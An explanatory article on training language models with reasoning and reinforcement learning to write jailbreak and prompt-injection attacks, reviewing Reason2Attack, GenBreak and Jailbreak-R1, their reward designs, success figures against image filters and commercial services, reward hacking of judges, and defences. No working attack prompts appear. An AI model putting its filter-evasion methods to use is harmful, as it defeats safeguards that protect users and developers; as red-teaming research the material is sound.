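# Training language models to write adversarial prompts with chain-of-thought fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

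## How a language model is trained to attack another

Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train them to refuse certain requests and to follow instructions only from certain people, but this training has gaps. An adversarial prompt is an input written to make an AI system do something its developer or user does not want. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Human testers can write adversarial prompts, but they are expensive and can try only a limited range of attacks. Since 2022, researchers have also trained language models to write these prompts, and since 2025 many of these attacker models have written out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the prompt.

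### The training loop

Training an attacker model takes two other systems. The target model is the one under attack. The judge, which can be a classifier, an ordinary program or a third language model, decides whether an attack succeeded. The attacker writes a prompt, the target responds, the judge scores the result, and a training algorithm uses the score to adjust the attacker's weights so that prompts like the successful ones become more likely. Written as an objective, training looks for the attacker that maximises

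$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{attacker},\; y \sim \text{target}(x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $r$ the judge's score. Nobody needs to see inside the target. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that sending queries and reading the replies is enough.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at Nvidia trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write attacks. A much larger model wrote a grading rubric for each goal, and a judge model applied it to the target's responses. The reward was low for output from which no attack could be extracted, slightly higher for a well-formed attack that failed, and high for a success. The trained attacker beat the original Qwen3-8B even on kinds of misbehaviour not used in training. The team measured success on these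 with separate detectors from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner, so the gain was not just from learning to score well with the training judge.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get content that the system is meant to refuse or block. A prompt injection makes a model follow instructions that should have no authority over it. In a direct prompt injection, as NIST defines it, the user supplies instructions that appear alongside more trusted ones, such as the developer's standing instructions. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap because overriding those standing instructions is one way to jailbreak a chatbot.

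In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the user is often the victim. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring tool to approve it. A language model predicts the next token from a run of text and has no boundary between commands and data, whereas a database can keep the two strictly apart.

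The kind of attack also determines what kind of judge is needed. A general classifier of harmful text is mostly adequate for jailbreaks. For injections, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, needed a judge with a separate criterion for every attack goal, because the same response can be right for one user's request and wrong for another's.

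### Two stages of training

Reasoning attackers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which practitioners call a cold start when reinforcement learning follows. Each training example contains a goal, reasoning and a finished prompt, and training raises the probability of every token in it. The model learns a way of planning an attack and a format that separates the reasoning from the prompt, so that a program can extract the prompt and send it to the target. But the examples are fixed in advance, and imitating them doesn't teach the model what works on the target it will face.

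In reinforcement learning, the attacker trains on its own output and learns from its failures as well as its successes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek on training a model to solve mathematics problems, compared several ways of training a model on its own answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the current version of the model worked better than fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model, though the gap opened only late in training. A method that also made wrong answers less likely did better still.

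In the same paper, reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer across repeated samples correct more often, but it did not improve the chance that at least one sample was correct. It seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model tested on two sets of maths problems. If the pattern carries over to attacks, an attacker that never succeeds after fine-tuning has little to gain from reinforcement learning.

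The attacker model may also refuse to attack. Beutel and colleagues avoided this by starting from a model without safety training. Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately started from a safety-trained model and still turned it into an effective attacker, so refusal training seems to offer little protection against anyone who can retrain the weights.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which has become a common algorithm for the second stage. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same input, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives each output an advantage:

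$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes four summaries of one news article and a judge scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The two summaries that scored 0.4 become less likely because the advantage depends only on how a score compares with the rest of the group, and theirs are below average. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them.

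In the basic version, every token of an output receives the same advantage. The attacker's chain of thought therefore gets the same credit or blame as the prompt that follows it, whether or not the reasoning helped.

Dividing by the spread gives extra weight to rare successes. In a group of eight attempts that either succeed (reward 1) or fail (reward 0), each success has an advantage of 1 if four succeed, but about 2.65 if only one does. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a later variant drops the division because it skews training toward questions that are very hard or very easy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a rare success among failures then weighs less, even though it may be just what the model needs to learn from. Most of an attacker's successes against a well-defended target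 are of this rare kind.

Clipping and a penalty keep the updates small. Clipping compares the probability that the updated model gives each token with the probability at the time of sampling. Once the ratio of the two has moved past a set margin in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the training objective, so a single lucky batch cannot change the model much. The penalty grows as the model's token probabilities drift from those of a reference copy, normally the model as it was when reinforcement learning began.

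### What an attack success rate measures

Papers report results as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack works. The figure means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack that works 1% of the time scores about 60% over 90 attempts, without having become any better. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried five indirect injection tasks on an AI agent 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The formula, however, predicts practically 100% from a starting rate of 57%. The actual rate was probably lower because the tasks differed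 in difficulty and repetition did little for the hardest.

A measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods against three open models. One method, translating requests into less widely spoken languages, succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Of 50 responses they reviewed from one target, 31 had only translated the request back into English. They also sent one model plain requests with no attack, 100 times each. The phrase-matching judge counted at least one success for every request, and the stricter judge did so for half of them.

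*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it validly. The percentages in different papers' abstracts don't meet these conditions, so they can't be used to rank attackers.

### Attackers before reasoning

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to attack a chatbot built on the same model. A classifier of offensive language judged the chatbot's replies. Before any attack training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. The team fine-tuned it on the successful questions, then trained it further using reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. These two stages came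 in the same order as in chain-of-thought attack training, but the attacker did not write out any reasoning before its questions.

Strengthening the drift penalty made the questions more varied but less successful. With the weakest penalty tested, more than 40% of questions succeeded, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". With the strongest, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries.

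Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, rewarded variety directly, with a term for how far apart the prompts in a batch lay in the target's internal representation of them. The target, GPT-2-xl, produced toxic text less than 1% of the time unprompted and 31% of the time, on average, in response to the trained attackers. When they removed the variety term, the attacker wrote prompts made almost entirely of two common words. None of these produced a toxic completion, whereas the DeepMind attacker had settled on prompts that worked.

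In OpenAI's method from late 2024, a language model first generated a long list of attack goals, each with a yes-or-no criterion for success. Beutel and colleagues then trained the attacker on those goals. They let it make several attempts in a row with its earlier ones in view, and rewarded each new attempt for differing from them. They multiplied the parts of the reward together, so a low score on one part lowered the total. For jailbreaks, the success score was the average of the scores from a general moderation classifier and the goal's own criterion. The results below are averages over ten attempts per goal against GPT-4 Turbo, and higher diversity means the attacks were less similar.

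| Attacker | Success, moderation classifier | Success, goal's own criterion | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt, no reinforcement learning | 1% | not given | 0.24 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Generated goals and rewards, single step | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
| Generated goals and rewards, several steps | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |

The multi-step attacker's success rate is ten points lower, but its attacks are much more varied (first and last columns). Only 3% of them got the target to do the specific thing asked for (middle column). Beutel and colleagues report that the attacker often optimised for the moderation classifier and largely ignored the goal. On indirect injections, where the goal's criterion was the only measure of success, the multi-step attacker succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 2% without reinforcement learning.

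All three projects predate attackers that reason in writing before they attack. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) used GRPO to train such attackers, along with single-turn and multi-turn ones, and found that they transferred well to targets they had not been trained against.

### Three problems for the newer attackers

A reward is sparse when attempts earn it so rarely that the model has little to learn from. Gopher's 3.7% failure rate gave the DeepMind team thousands of successful attacks to start from, but attacks on current frontier models succeed far less often. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, describes how every attempt in nearly every group fails, so the advantages are all zero and the attacker does not change. Some newer methods therefore give partial credit to attempts that meet some of the conditions for a successful attack.

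The training objective leads to mode collapse, in which the attacker narrows to a few attacks and repeats them. Expected reward has no term for variety, so the attacker can score well by repeating one reliable attack. This is of little use to a developer, who learns of only one weakness and patches only that one.

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, here usually by fooling the judge. Casper and colleagues encountered it when they tried to make GPT-3 state falsehoods, using a judge trained on an existing set of true and false claims. The attacker learned to produce toxic nonsense, which the judge reliably labelled false. A new judge, trained on 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements that people had labelled true, false or neither, worked better. Beutel and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2024, since an attacker can earn the same reward by exploiting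 a weakness in the judge as by exploiting one in the target.

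## Reason2Attack: rewards for length, stealthiness and effectiveness

Text-to-image models generate a picture from a written prompt, and the companies that run them usually filter both the prompt and the picture. The text filter blocks a prompt if it contains a word on a blocklist or if a classifier scores it as unsafe. The image filter withholds a finished picture if it looks unsafe. A jailbreak prompt has to get past both filters and still produce the kind of picture they are meant to stop. These aims conflict, because the more plainly a prompt describes the unsafe picture, the easier it is to catch.

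*Reason2Attack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to write prompts of this kind. The team released a first version in March 2025, and the AAAI conference published a revised one a year later. The attacker model receives a request that the filters block, writes out its reasoning, and then writes a reworded prompt. The main target was Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model from 2022, with one text filter and one image filter. The team started from a copy of Llama 3 that someone had already fine-tuned to stop refusing requests.

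Earlier attacks on image models were of two kinds. Some searched for strings of made-up words that the image model represents in much the same way as the forbidden content. These strings look like gibberish, and text filters catch most of them. Others asked a language model to reword the request using a strategy that a person had devised. The results read naturally, but people are slow to invent strategies, and a language model that knows nothing about the target or its filters needs many tries. Zhang and colleagues wanted to replace the many strategies with a single general one and to train the attacker on the target's responses.

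### Reasoning examples from a knowledge graph

The general strategy comes from Frame Semantics, a linguistic theory associated with Charles Fillmore, which holds that people understand a word against a background situation. For example, "sell" makes sense only to someone who already knows about buyers, goods and money. Zhang and colleagues apply this to text filters. A phrase with no sensitive meaning of its own can acquire one in the right context, so a filter may pass a prompt that still produces a sensitive image. They argue that the earlier hand-made strategies were all special cases of this idea.

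To turn the idea into training data, they built a pipeline with four steps:

1. A language model picks out the sensitive words in a request, and a knowledge graph (a public database of how concepts relate) supplies related concepts for them.
2. The language model writes a short explanation of the context in which each related concept would suggest the original one.
3. It rewrites the request once for each concept. The team runs every rewritten prompt against the target and throws away those that fail.
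4. GPT-4o turns each surviving prompt, with its concept and context, into a fluent piece of step-by-step reasoning.

The pipeline produced 400 examples, 100 in each of four categories: sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content.

GPT-4o wrote the reasoning only after the team knew that the prompt worked. The search tried several candidates and discarded some, but the written reasoning goes directly from the request to the successful prompt. Because the data omits the failures, the attacker cannot learn from it why one rewording passed the filter and a similar one did not. The team collected another 2,490 blocked requests for the reinforcement learning stage.

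### The reward terms

The second stage uses GRPO, with a reward built from four parts. Here $x_{\text{sen}}$ is the blocked request, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's prompt and $y$ is the resulting picture. The length term is 1 if the prompt is under 77 tokens and 0 otherwise. Stable Diffusion accepts a limited number of tokens, so the end of a longer prompt could be lost. The stealthiness term is 1 if the prompt gets past the safety mechanism and 0 otherwise, so it does not measure how natural the prompt sounds.

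The effectiveness term measures how well the picture matches the original request:

$$R_{\text{effec}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{Sim}(y, x_{\text{sen}}) > 0.26 \\ \text{Sim}(y, x_{\text{sen}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The similarity score comes from CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space, and measures how close they are in that space. The threshold of 0.26 comes from earlier work on the same target. The reward jumps from about 0.26 for a picture just below the threshold to 1 for a picture just above it.

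The fourth part is a multiplier, $R_{\text{think}}$, which is 1 if the output contains a marked-off section of reasoning and 0 if it goes straight to the prompt. The full reward is

$$r = R_{\text{think}} \times \left(0.2\,R_{\text{length}} + 0.8\,R_{\text{stealth}} + R_{\text{effec}}\right)$$

with a maximum of 2.0. An attacker that skips the reasoning gets nothing, however good its prompt. But the multiplier only checks that reasoning is there. A line of filler between the markers would satisfy it.

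In the March 2025 version of the paper, the equation for effectiveness compared the generated image with the attacker's prompt, although the problem definition compared it with the original request. Taken literally, the equation would have given the maximum effectiveness score to any harmless prompt whose image matched it. This was probably a notation error, since the description of the experiments already compared the image with the original request and the AAAI version corrects the equation.

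The corrected reward still has a loophole. If the attacker writes a short, harmless prompt that passes the filters, and the resulting picture has a similarity of 0.2 to the original request, the prompt earns 0.2 for length, 0.8 for stealthiness and 0.2 for effectiveness. That is 1.2 of a possible 2.0, even though the attack has failed. The reward also uses similarity to the request as a proxy for whether the picture is sensitive, with no term that checks this directly. A picture might match the people, the setting and the lighting closely enough to cross the threshold while leaving out the sensitive content.

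### What partial credit changes

Zhang and colleagues call their formula an attack process reward because it gives credit for conditions that a successful attack must meet. An outcome reward would give credit only when a prompt both passes the filters and produces a sensitive picture. They use partial credit to address the sparse reward problem, since it can give the attempts in a group different scores even when all of them fail.

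For example, four prompts written for the same request might earn rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.2. The first is too long and the filter blocks it, so there is no picture to score for effectiveness. The filter also blocks the second and third, which are shorter. The fourth is the harmless prompt from above. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.47. The first row of the table shows the resulting advantages, and the other rows show two groups that each contain one full success.

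| Process rewards in the group | Advantages, process reward | Advantages, outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.2, 1.2 | −0.85, −0.43, −0.43, 1.71 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 1.2, 2.0 | −0.93, −0.93, 0.40, 1.46 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 2.0 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

In the first group, the attacker can learn from the process reward but not from the outcome reward. However, the process reward trains it to write more prompts like the harmless one, which helps only if such prompts are a step toward ones that both pass the filters and work.

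The second group shows the drawback more clearly. It contains a real success, so the outcome reward makes that prompt more likely and the other three less likely. The process reward also makes the harmless prompt more likely, because its score of 1.2 is above the group's average of 0.9. In the third group, the two rewards produce identical updates, because under each reward the three failures get the same score and the one success scores higher.

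Training may close the loophole by itself. Once the attacker reliably gets past the filters, every prompt in a group earns the same 0.8 for stealthiness, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Suppose four harmless prompts all pass, with similarities of 0.15, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.19. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a difference of a few hundredths affects the attacker's training about as much as a full success would. But image models produce a different picture each time they run, so a small gain in similarity may be due to chance, and GRPO reinforces it as if it were a real improvement.

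### The ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The main experiment used 400 test requests, 100 per category, and allowed six attempts at each. To find out which parts of the training mattered, Zhang and colleagues compared five versions of the attacker:

| Training | Sexual | Violent | Disturbing | Illegal | Average | Average attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 4.5 |
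| Fine-tuning on the reasoning examples | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 3.6 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 3.3 |
| Process reward only | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then process reward | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.5 |

(The March 2025 version labelled the last row as using the outcome reward. The AAAI version corrects the label.)

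The process reward clearly beat the outcome reward, by 13 points, when both started from the untrained model. Fine-tuning on the reasoning examples raised success by 25 points on its own, but by only three when the process reward was also used. Based on the figures for each category, those three points are about 14 more successes out of 400, half of them on sexual content. The table has no error bars, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance. So reinforcement learning alone could provide most of the gain that came from the knowledge graph, the theory and the 400 worked examples.

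Reason2Attack does not report results for fine-tuning followed by the outcome reward, which would be the most informative comparison about sparse rewards. If all requests were equally hard, the untrained attacker's 49% success over six attempts would correspond to about 11% per attempt. At that rate, a group of eight attempts, the size used in the paper, would contain at least one success about 59% of the time. After fine-tuning, the per-attempt rate would be about 20%, and more than four groups in five would contain a success. These rough figures suggest that even at the start of training, many groups contained a success to reward, and the outcome reward did raise success by 25 points. After fine-tuning, it might have done nearly as well as the process reward. The case for partial credit is stronger where almost every attempt fails, as with prompt injections against well-defended models.

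The ablation also doesn't remove the length, stealthiness and effectiveness terms one at a time. In the closest test, the team varied the weight on length from 0 to 1 and gave the remainder to stealthiness. Smaller weights generally worked better, so they chose 0.2. But the success rate stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.90 over the whole range, even when stealthiness had no weight.

A blocked prompt produces no picture, so it gets no reward for effectiveness. The effectiveness term therefore already rewards getting past the filters, and the stealthiness term mostly rewards the same thing again. It adds only a reward for prompts that pass the filters but produce the wrong picture, which is the loophole. No version of the experiment removed the effectiveness term, so we don't know how far the attacker would drift toward harmless prompts without it.

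The experiment also doesn't show what the chain of thought contributes. Every trained version was supposed to reason before writing. The experiment had no version trained on the same successful prompts without the reasoning, or with the same reward without the multiplier. The gain from fine-tuning could come from learning to reason about context, or just from seeing 400 prompts that worked.

### How hard the test was

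The fully trained attacker succeeded more often than seven earlier methods on the same target, reaching 90% with an average of 2.5 attempts. The best of the seven, which has a language model disguise requests with cultural references, succeeded 69% of the time and needed an average of 21.7 attempts. Three of the other methods had only one attempt per request, while the new attacker had six, so their scores of 13% to 30% look worse than they should. But Zhang and colleagues report that their attacker succeeds about 60% of the time on a single attempt, which is still twice the best of the three.

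If attempts were independent, a 60% chance of success per attempt would give a more than 99% chance of at least one success in six. The actual figure was 90%, so some requests failed no matter how many times the attacker tried.

The count of 2.5 attempts excludes those made in training. A single pass through the 2,490 training requests, with eight attempts at each, sends almost 20,000 prompts to the target. This is practical when the target is an open model running on the researchers' own machines, but a commercial service could easily notice an account sending thousands of prompts that its filters block. The method still saves queries for someone who trains once and then attacks many times.

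The prompts were not especially natural, either. Zhang and colleagues measured naturalness by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. The attacker's prompts averaged 98 after fine-tuning and 155 after reinforcement learning, compared with 61 for the cultural-reference method and over 14,000 for two of the gibberish methods. Reinforcement learning made the prompts more effective but slightly less natural, as one would expect when the reward has no term for fluency.

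The image filter was weak except on sexual content. Before the main tests, the team switched off all filters and compared the classifier used as the image filter with the judge they planned to use. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifier flagged 78% of sexual requests, but only 12% of illegal ones, 4% of violent ones and 2% of disturbing ones. In those last three categories, the attacker had little more than the text filter to beat. The attacker scored lowest, at 0.83, on sexual content, where both filters worked.

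InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, judged each picture by answering three yes-or-no questions, and two yes answers were enough for the picture to be labeled unsafe. Two of the questions asked generally about safety and ethics, so a picture could count as a success in the "illegal" category without the judge finding anything illegal in it. The target model generated four pictures per prompt, and one unsafe picture was enough for the attack to succeed, which gave the attacker up to 24 chances per request.

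In the same check, the judge flagged 83% to 100% of the sensitive requests, depending on the image model and the category. But the check included no harmless pictures, so it doesn't measure how often the judge raises false alarms. Because each request gets 24 chances, even a modest false alarm rate would add false successes to the count.

The choice of judge matters as much for image models as it does for chatbots. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) scored the same attacks with three judges. An older method called FLIRT succeeded 50.1% of the time against Stable Diffusion 3.5 according to Gemma 3, a general model from Google; 43.4% according to LLaVA Guard, a model built for judging image safety; and 1.3% according to Google's commercial SafeSearch service. SafeSearch isn't necessarily right, but when judges disagree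 this much, a figure such as 0.90 from one of them is little evidence of how harmful the pictures were.

Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker on similarity scores from CLIP but used a different model to judge the final results, which makes their findings more convincing. An attacker that had only learned to fool CLIP would probably have done badly in the test, and this one did not.

### Transfer to other image models

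Zhang and colleagues tested whether the prompts were specific to Stable Diffusion 1.4 by sending them to other image models without retraining the attacker. With filters attached, the success rate was 78% on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 66% for the best earlier method, and 68% on FLUX, a newer open model, compared with 60%.

They also tried two commercial systems, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. DALL·E 3 blocks listed words and also rewrites prompts before drawing from them. The March 2025 version included the result of sending the original requests unchanged, which is needed to see what the attack added. The attack figures allow up to six attempts:

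| System | Content | Original requests | Attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Sexual | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| DALL·E 3 | Violent | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| DALL·E 3 | Average | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Midjourney | Sexual | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Midjourney | Violent | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Midjourney | Average | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The result on DALL·E 3 is strong evidence of transfer, because the original requests almost never worked there. On Midjourney, the attack doubled the success rate for sexual content but barely changed it for violent content, from 72% with the original requests to 73%. The 73% alone would therefore exaggerate the attack's effect. Midjourney may simply have allowed much of what the judge called unsafe.

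The AAAI version adds two categories, disturbing and illegal content, which brings the average success rate across all four to 66% on DALL·E 3 and 62% on Midjourney. It leaves out results for the original requests, so readers can't tell how much of the success in the two added categories was due to the attack.

In a later attack, described in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026), several language model agents debate how to get past a mix of filters. The attack supplements the filters' yes-or-no answers with graded scores. It succeeded 44% and 49% of the time on two sets of requests to DALL·E 3, about double the rate of the best competing method in the paper's tests. These figures are not comparable with those from the earlier work because the requests, the judge and the number of attempts allowed all differ.

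### Another team's test of the attack

Independent tests of an attack are more reliable than its developers' own, because developers have reason to choose conditions that suit it. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025), a study of concept erasure, used Zhang and colleagues' attack as a baseline. Concept erasure is a defence that changes an image model's weights so that it can no longer draw a given thing. On the unmodified FLUX.1, the attack succeeded on 67.9% of nudity requests and 71.9% of violence requests. Though trained to get round filters, it still succeeded on between 40% and 73% of nudity requests across seven versions with concepts erased.

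Ring-A-Bell, an older method that produces gibberish prompts, did better than the reasoning attacker on violence. The stronger of its two variants scored 81.7% on the unmodified model and also beat the reasoning attacker on all seven erased versions. On nudity, the reasoning attacker did better in every case.

Zhang and colleagues had also tested Ring-A-Bell on FLUX, where it succeeded only 2% of the time, most likely because the text filter easily catches gibberish prompts. Concept erasure doesn't screen the wording of prompts, so gibberish prompts are not at a disadvantage against it. The reasoning attacker's large lead in the original paper therefore came partly from its ability to get past one kind of text filter, which its reward had trained it to do.

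This study tested the attack but not the training, so it does not show whether the process reward would outperform the outcome reward again, or whether the reasoning examples would help more on a second attempt.

### A reward that pays only for harmful pictures

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GenBreak*, trained an attacker on the same kind of target three months later, and their reward closes the loophole for harmless prompts. They also used fine-tuning followed by GRPO, with a smaller model of one billion parameters, but their reward has no term for written-out reasoning. A set of detectors scores how harmful each picture is, and this score, $R_{\text{tox}}$, is one part of the reward. The term for getting past the filters is the same score again, paid only if the attempt passes:

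$$R_{\text{bypass}} = R_{\text{tox}} \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the prompt and the picture pass every filter} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A harmless prompt whose picture scores 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05 for passing, whereas the stealthiness term in the earlier method would give it 0.8. Wang and colleagues say they avoided a plain yes-or-no reward for this reason.

They still give partial credit, but for the opposite near miss, a harmful picture that the filter stops. That picture earns its harm score, while a harmless picture that passes earns almost nothing. This requires scoring the pictures that the filter stopped. Researchers running an open model on their own machines can do this, and so can the company that runs a service, but an outsider attacking a commercial service never sees those pictures. Zhang and colleagues' reward requires only what an outsider can observe.

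The results of other attacks show both halves of the problem. Wang and colleagues trained one attacker on harm scores alone, using a filtered Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its pictures for nudity were very harmful (0.84 on average, on a scale where 0.5 counted as harmful), but only 0.7% of its prompts produced a harmful picture that got past the filters. An older method called ART had the reverse problem, as would an attacker that settled for 1.2 points out of 2.0. On three commercial services, 89% to 97% of ART's nudity prompts passed, but at most 6% of all its prompts produced a harmful picture.

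With the combined reward, 60.8% of nudity prompts, 89.7% of violence prompts and 84.6% of hateful-content prompts passed the filters and produced a harmful picture on a single attempt. The nudity prompts succeeded on 70%, 30% and 47% of single attempts at the same three commercial services, without retraining the model. On hateful content at one service, a competing method succeeded more often than Reason2Attack, at 90% compared with 75%.

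In tests on nudity, Wang and colleagues also removed terms from their reward separately. Without the term that rewards passing the filters, the attacker struggled to evade them. Without the term that rewards avoiding explicit keywords, it relied heavily on those keywords. The terms for variety kept it from settling early on a few prompts. The attacker trained on harm scores alone, without these terms, scored 0.07 for variety of wording, compared with 0.71 for the full method.

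Reason2Attack's reward has no term for variety, and its results don't include a measure of it, so mode collapse could have gone unnoticed.

### Attackers without this training, and defences

Other recent attackers need less training or none. In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues fine-tune a language model that then attacks without repeatedly querying the target. *AutoPrompt* (2025) alternates between searching for effective additions to a prompt and fine-tuning the language model on the results. Ma and colleagues object to trained attackers because training takes a lot of data and computing power. Their attacker keeps its weights fixed and adjusts its choice of words using feedback from earlier attempts. They score each attempt by how harmful the picture is, then subtract a smaller penalty for how harmful the prompt looks, so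 a harmless prompt with a harmless picture gains nothing here either.

Several newer defences monitor image generation instead of the prompt's wording. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, point out that filters before and after generation leave the process in between unguarded. Their system inspects the image as it forms and repaints the unsafe parts. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a detector that reads the image model's internal signals during the first few generation steps and can stop the process there. Rewording a prompt should help less against such checks, because a successful attack must still produce a sensitive image.

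*InGuard* (2026) checks both the internal representation of the prompt and an early estimate of the picture. It reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% on five open models and interfered with harmless prompts much less than an external filter did. However, the test prompts were descriptions generated from real images, and prompts from a model trained to defeat the defence would be a harder test.

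*DiSCO* (2026) tests a defence against actual attacks, where the improvement is smaller. The defence adds a suffix to the user's prompt that steers the image away from unsafe content, and it needs no access to the image model's internals. Across four image models, four existing defences and four attacks, it cut the attacks' average success rate from 32.9% to 18.8%.

Defences that steer generation towards safe images would also change what an attacker can learn. *SafeGuider* (2025), for example, produces a safe picture from an unsafe request that a filter would refuse. If the system never refuses, every prompt earns the full 0.8 for stealthiness, and the term cancels out of the advantages. An attacker using Zhang and colleagues' reward could then learn only from prompt length and the similarity between picture and request.

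## Jailbreak-R1: training in stages to keep attacks varied

*Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) included variety in the reward, which Reason2Attack did not. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to jailbreak chatbots by reasoning about a forbidden request and then writing a single prompt. They first fine-tuned the model on worked examples, then had it practise without a target in a warm-up stage, and finally had it attack copies of a target whose safety training they had partly undone.

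### Why a trained attacker narrows

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how rewarding only success affects the variety of attacks. In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter attacker trained with GRPO against a fixed target, writing 16 attacks for each of 96 goals in every round. Tava tracked the average distance between attacks on the same goal in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The distance had halved after 12 rounds. In every round after the 20th, at least 80% of the attacks opened with the same four words.

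From the first round on, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall, so rewarding success pulled the attacker toward a narrower set. Attacks that resembled an earlier success worked about 13 percentage points more often than the rest. Each experiment ran only once, so the exact figures could easily change on a second run. A measure based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed, so an attacker can repeat one idea in new words without a word-overlap measure detecting it.

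### The cold start and what reasoning added

The cold start uses no reward. Guo and colleagues took jailbreaks from WildTeaming, a public collection built from tactics that real chatbot users tried. They removed very long prompts and prompts that had drifted from their goal, then picked 2,000 of the rest to be as different from one another as possible. They gave Qwen2.5-7B each of these as an example, along with a goal, and asked it to write a plan and a new prompt. They then fine-tuned the same model on the results. None of the filters checked whether a prompt worked, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that succeeded.

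Guo and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helped, a question that the Reason2Attack experiments left open. Telling the untrained model to think before writing did not improve its attacks, but reasoning clearly raised its success rate after fine-tuning had taught it to reason. This is likely because a general chatbot has seen few jailbreak plans, so its reasoning contains little of use until it has examples to copy.

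This comparison came before any reinforcement learning. The team did not put an attacker without reasoning through the full training, so it remains unclear how much of the final success rate depends on reasoning.

### Rewards for staying on the goal and for being different

The warm-up uses 1,000 goals. For each one the attacker writes a group of six prompts, and each prompt earns

$$R_{\text{warm}} = R_{\text{consis}} + R_{\text{div}}$$

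The consistency term is 1 if a small classifier finds that the prompt still asks for what the goal asks for, and 0 otherwise. Without it, an attacker could score well on variety by writing about something else. The diversity term compares the on-goal prompts in a group with one another. If there are $n$ of them, each gets

$$R_{\text{div}} = \frac{\text{rank}}{n-1}$$

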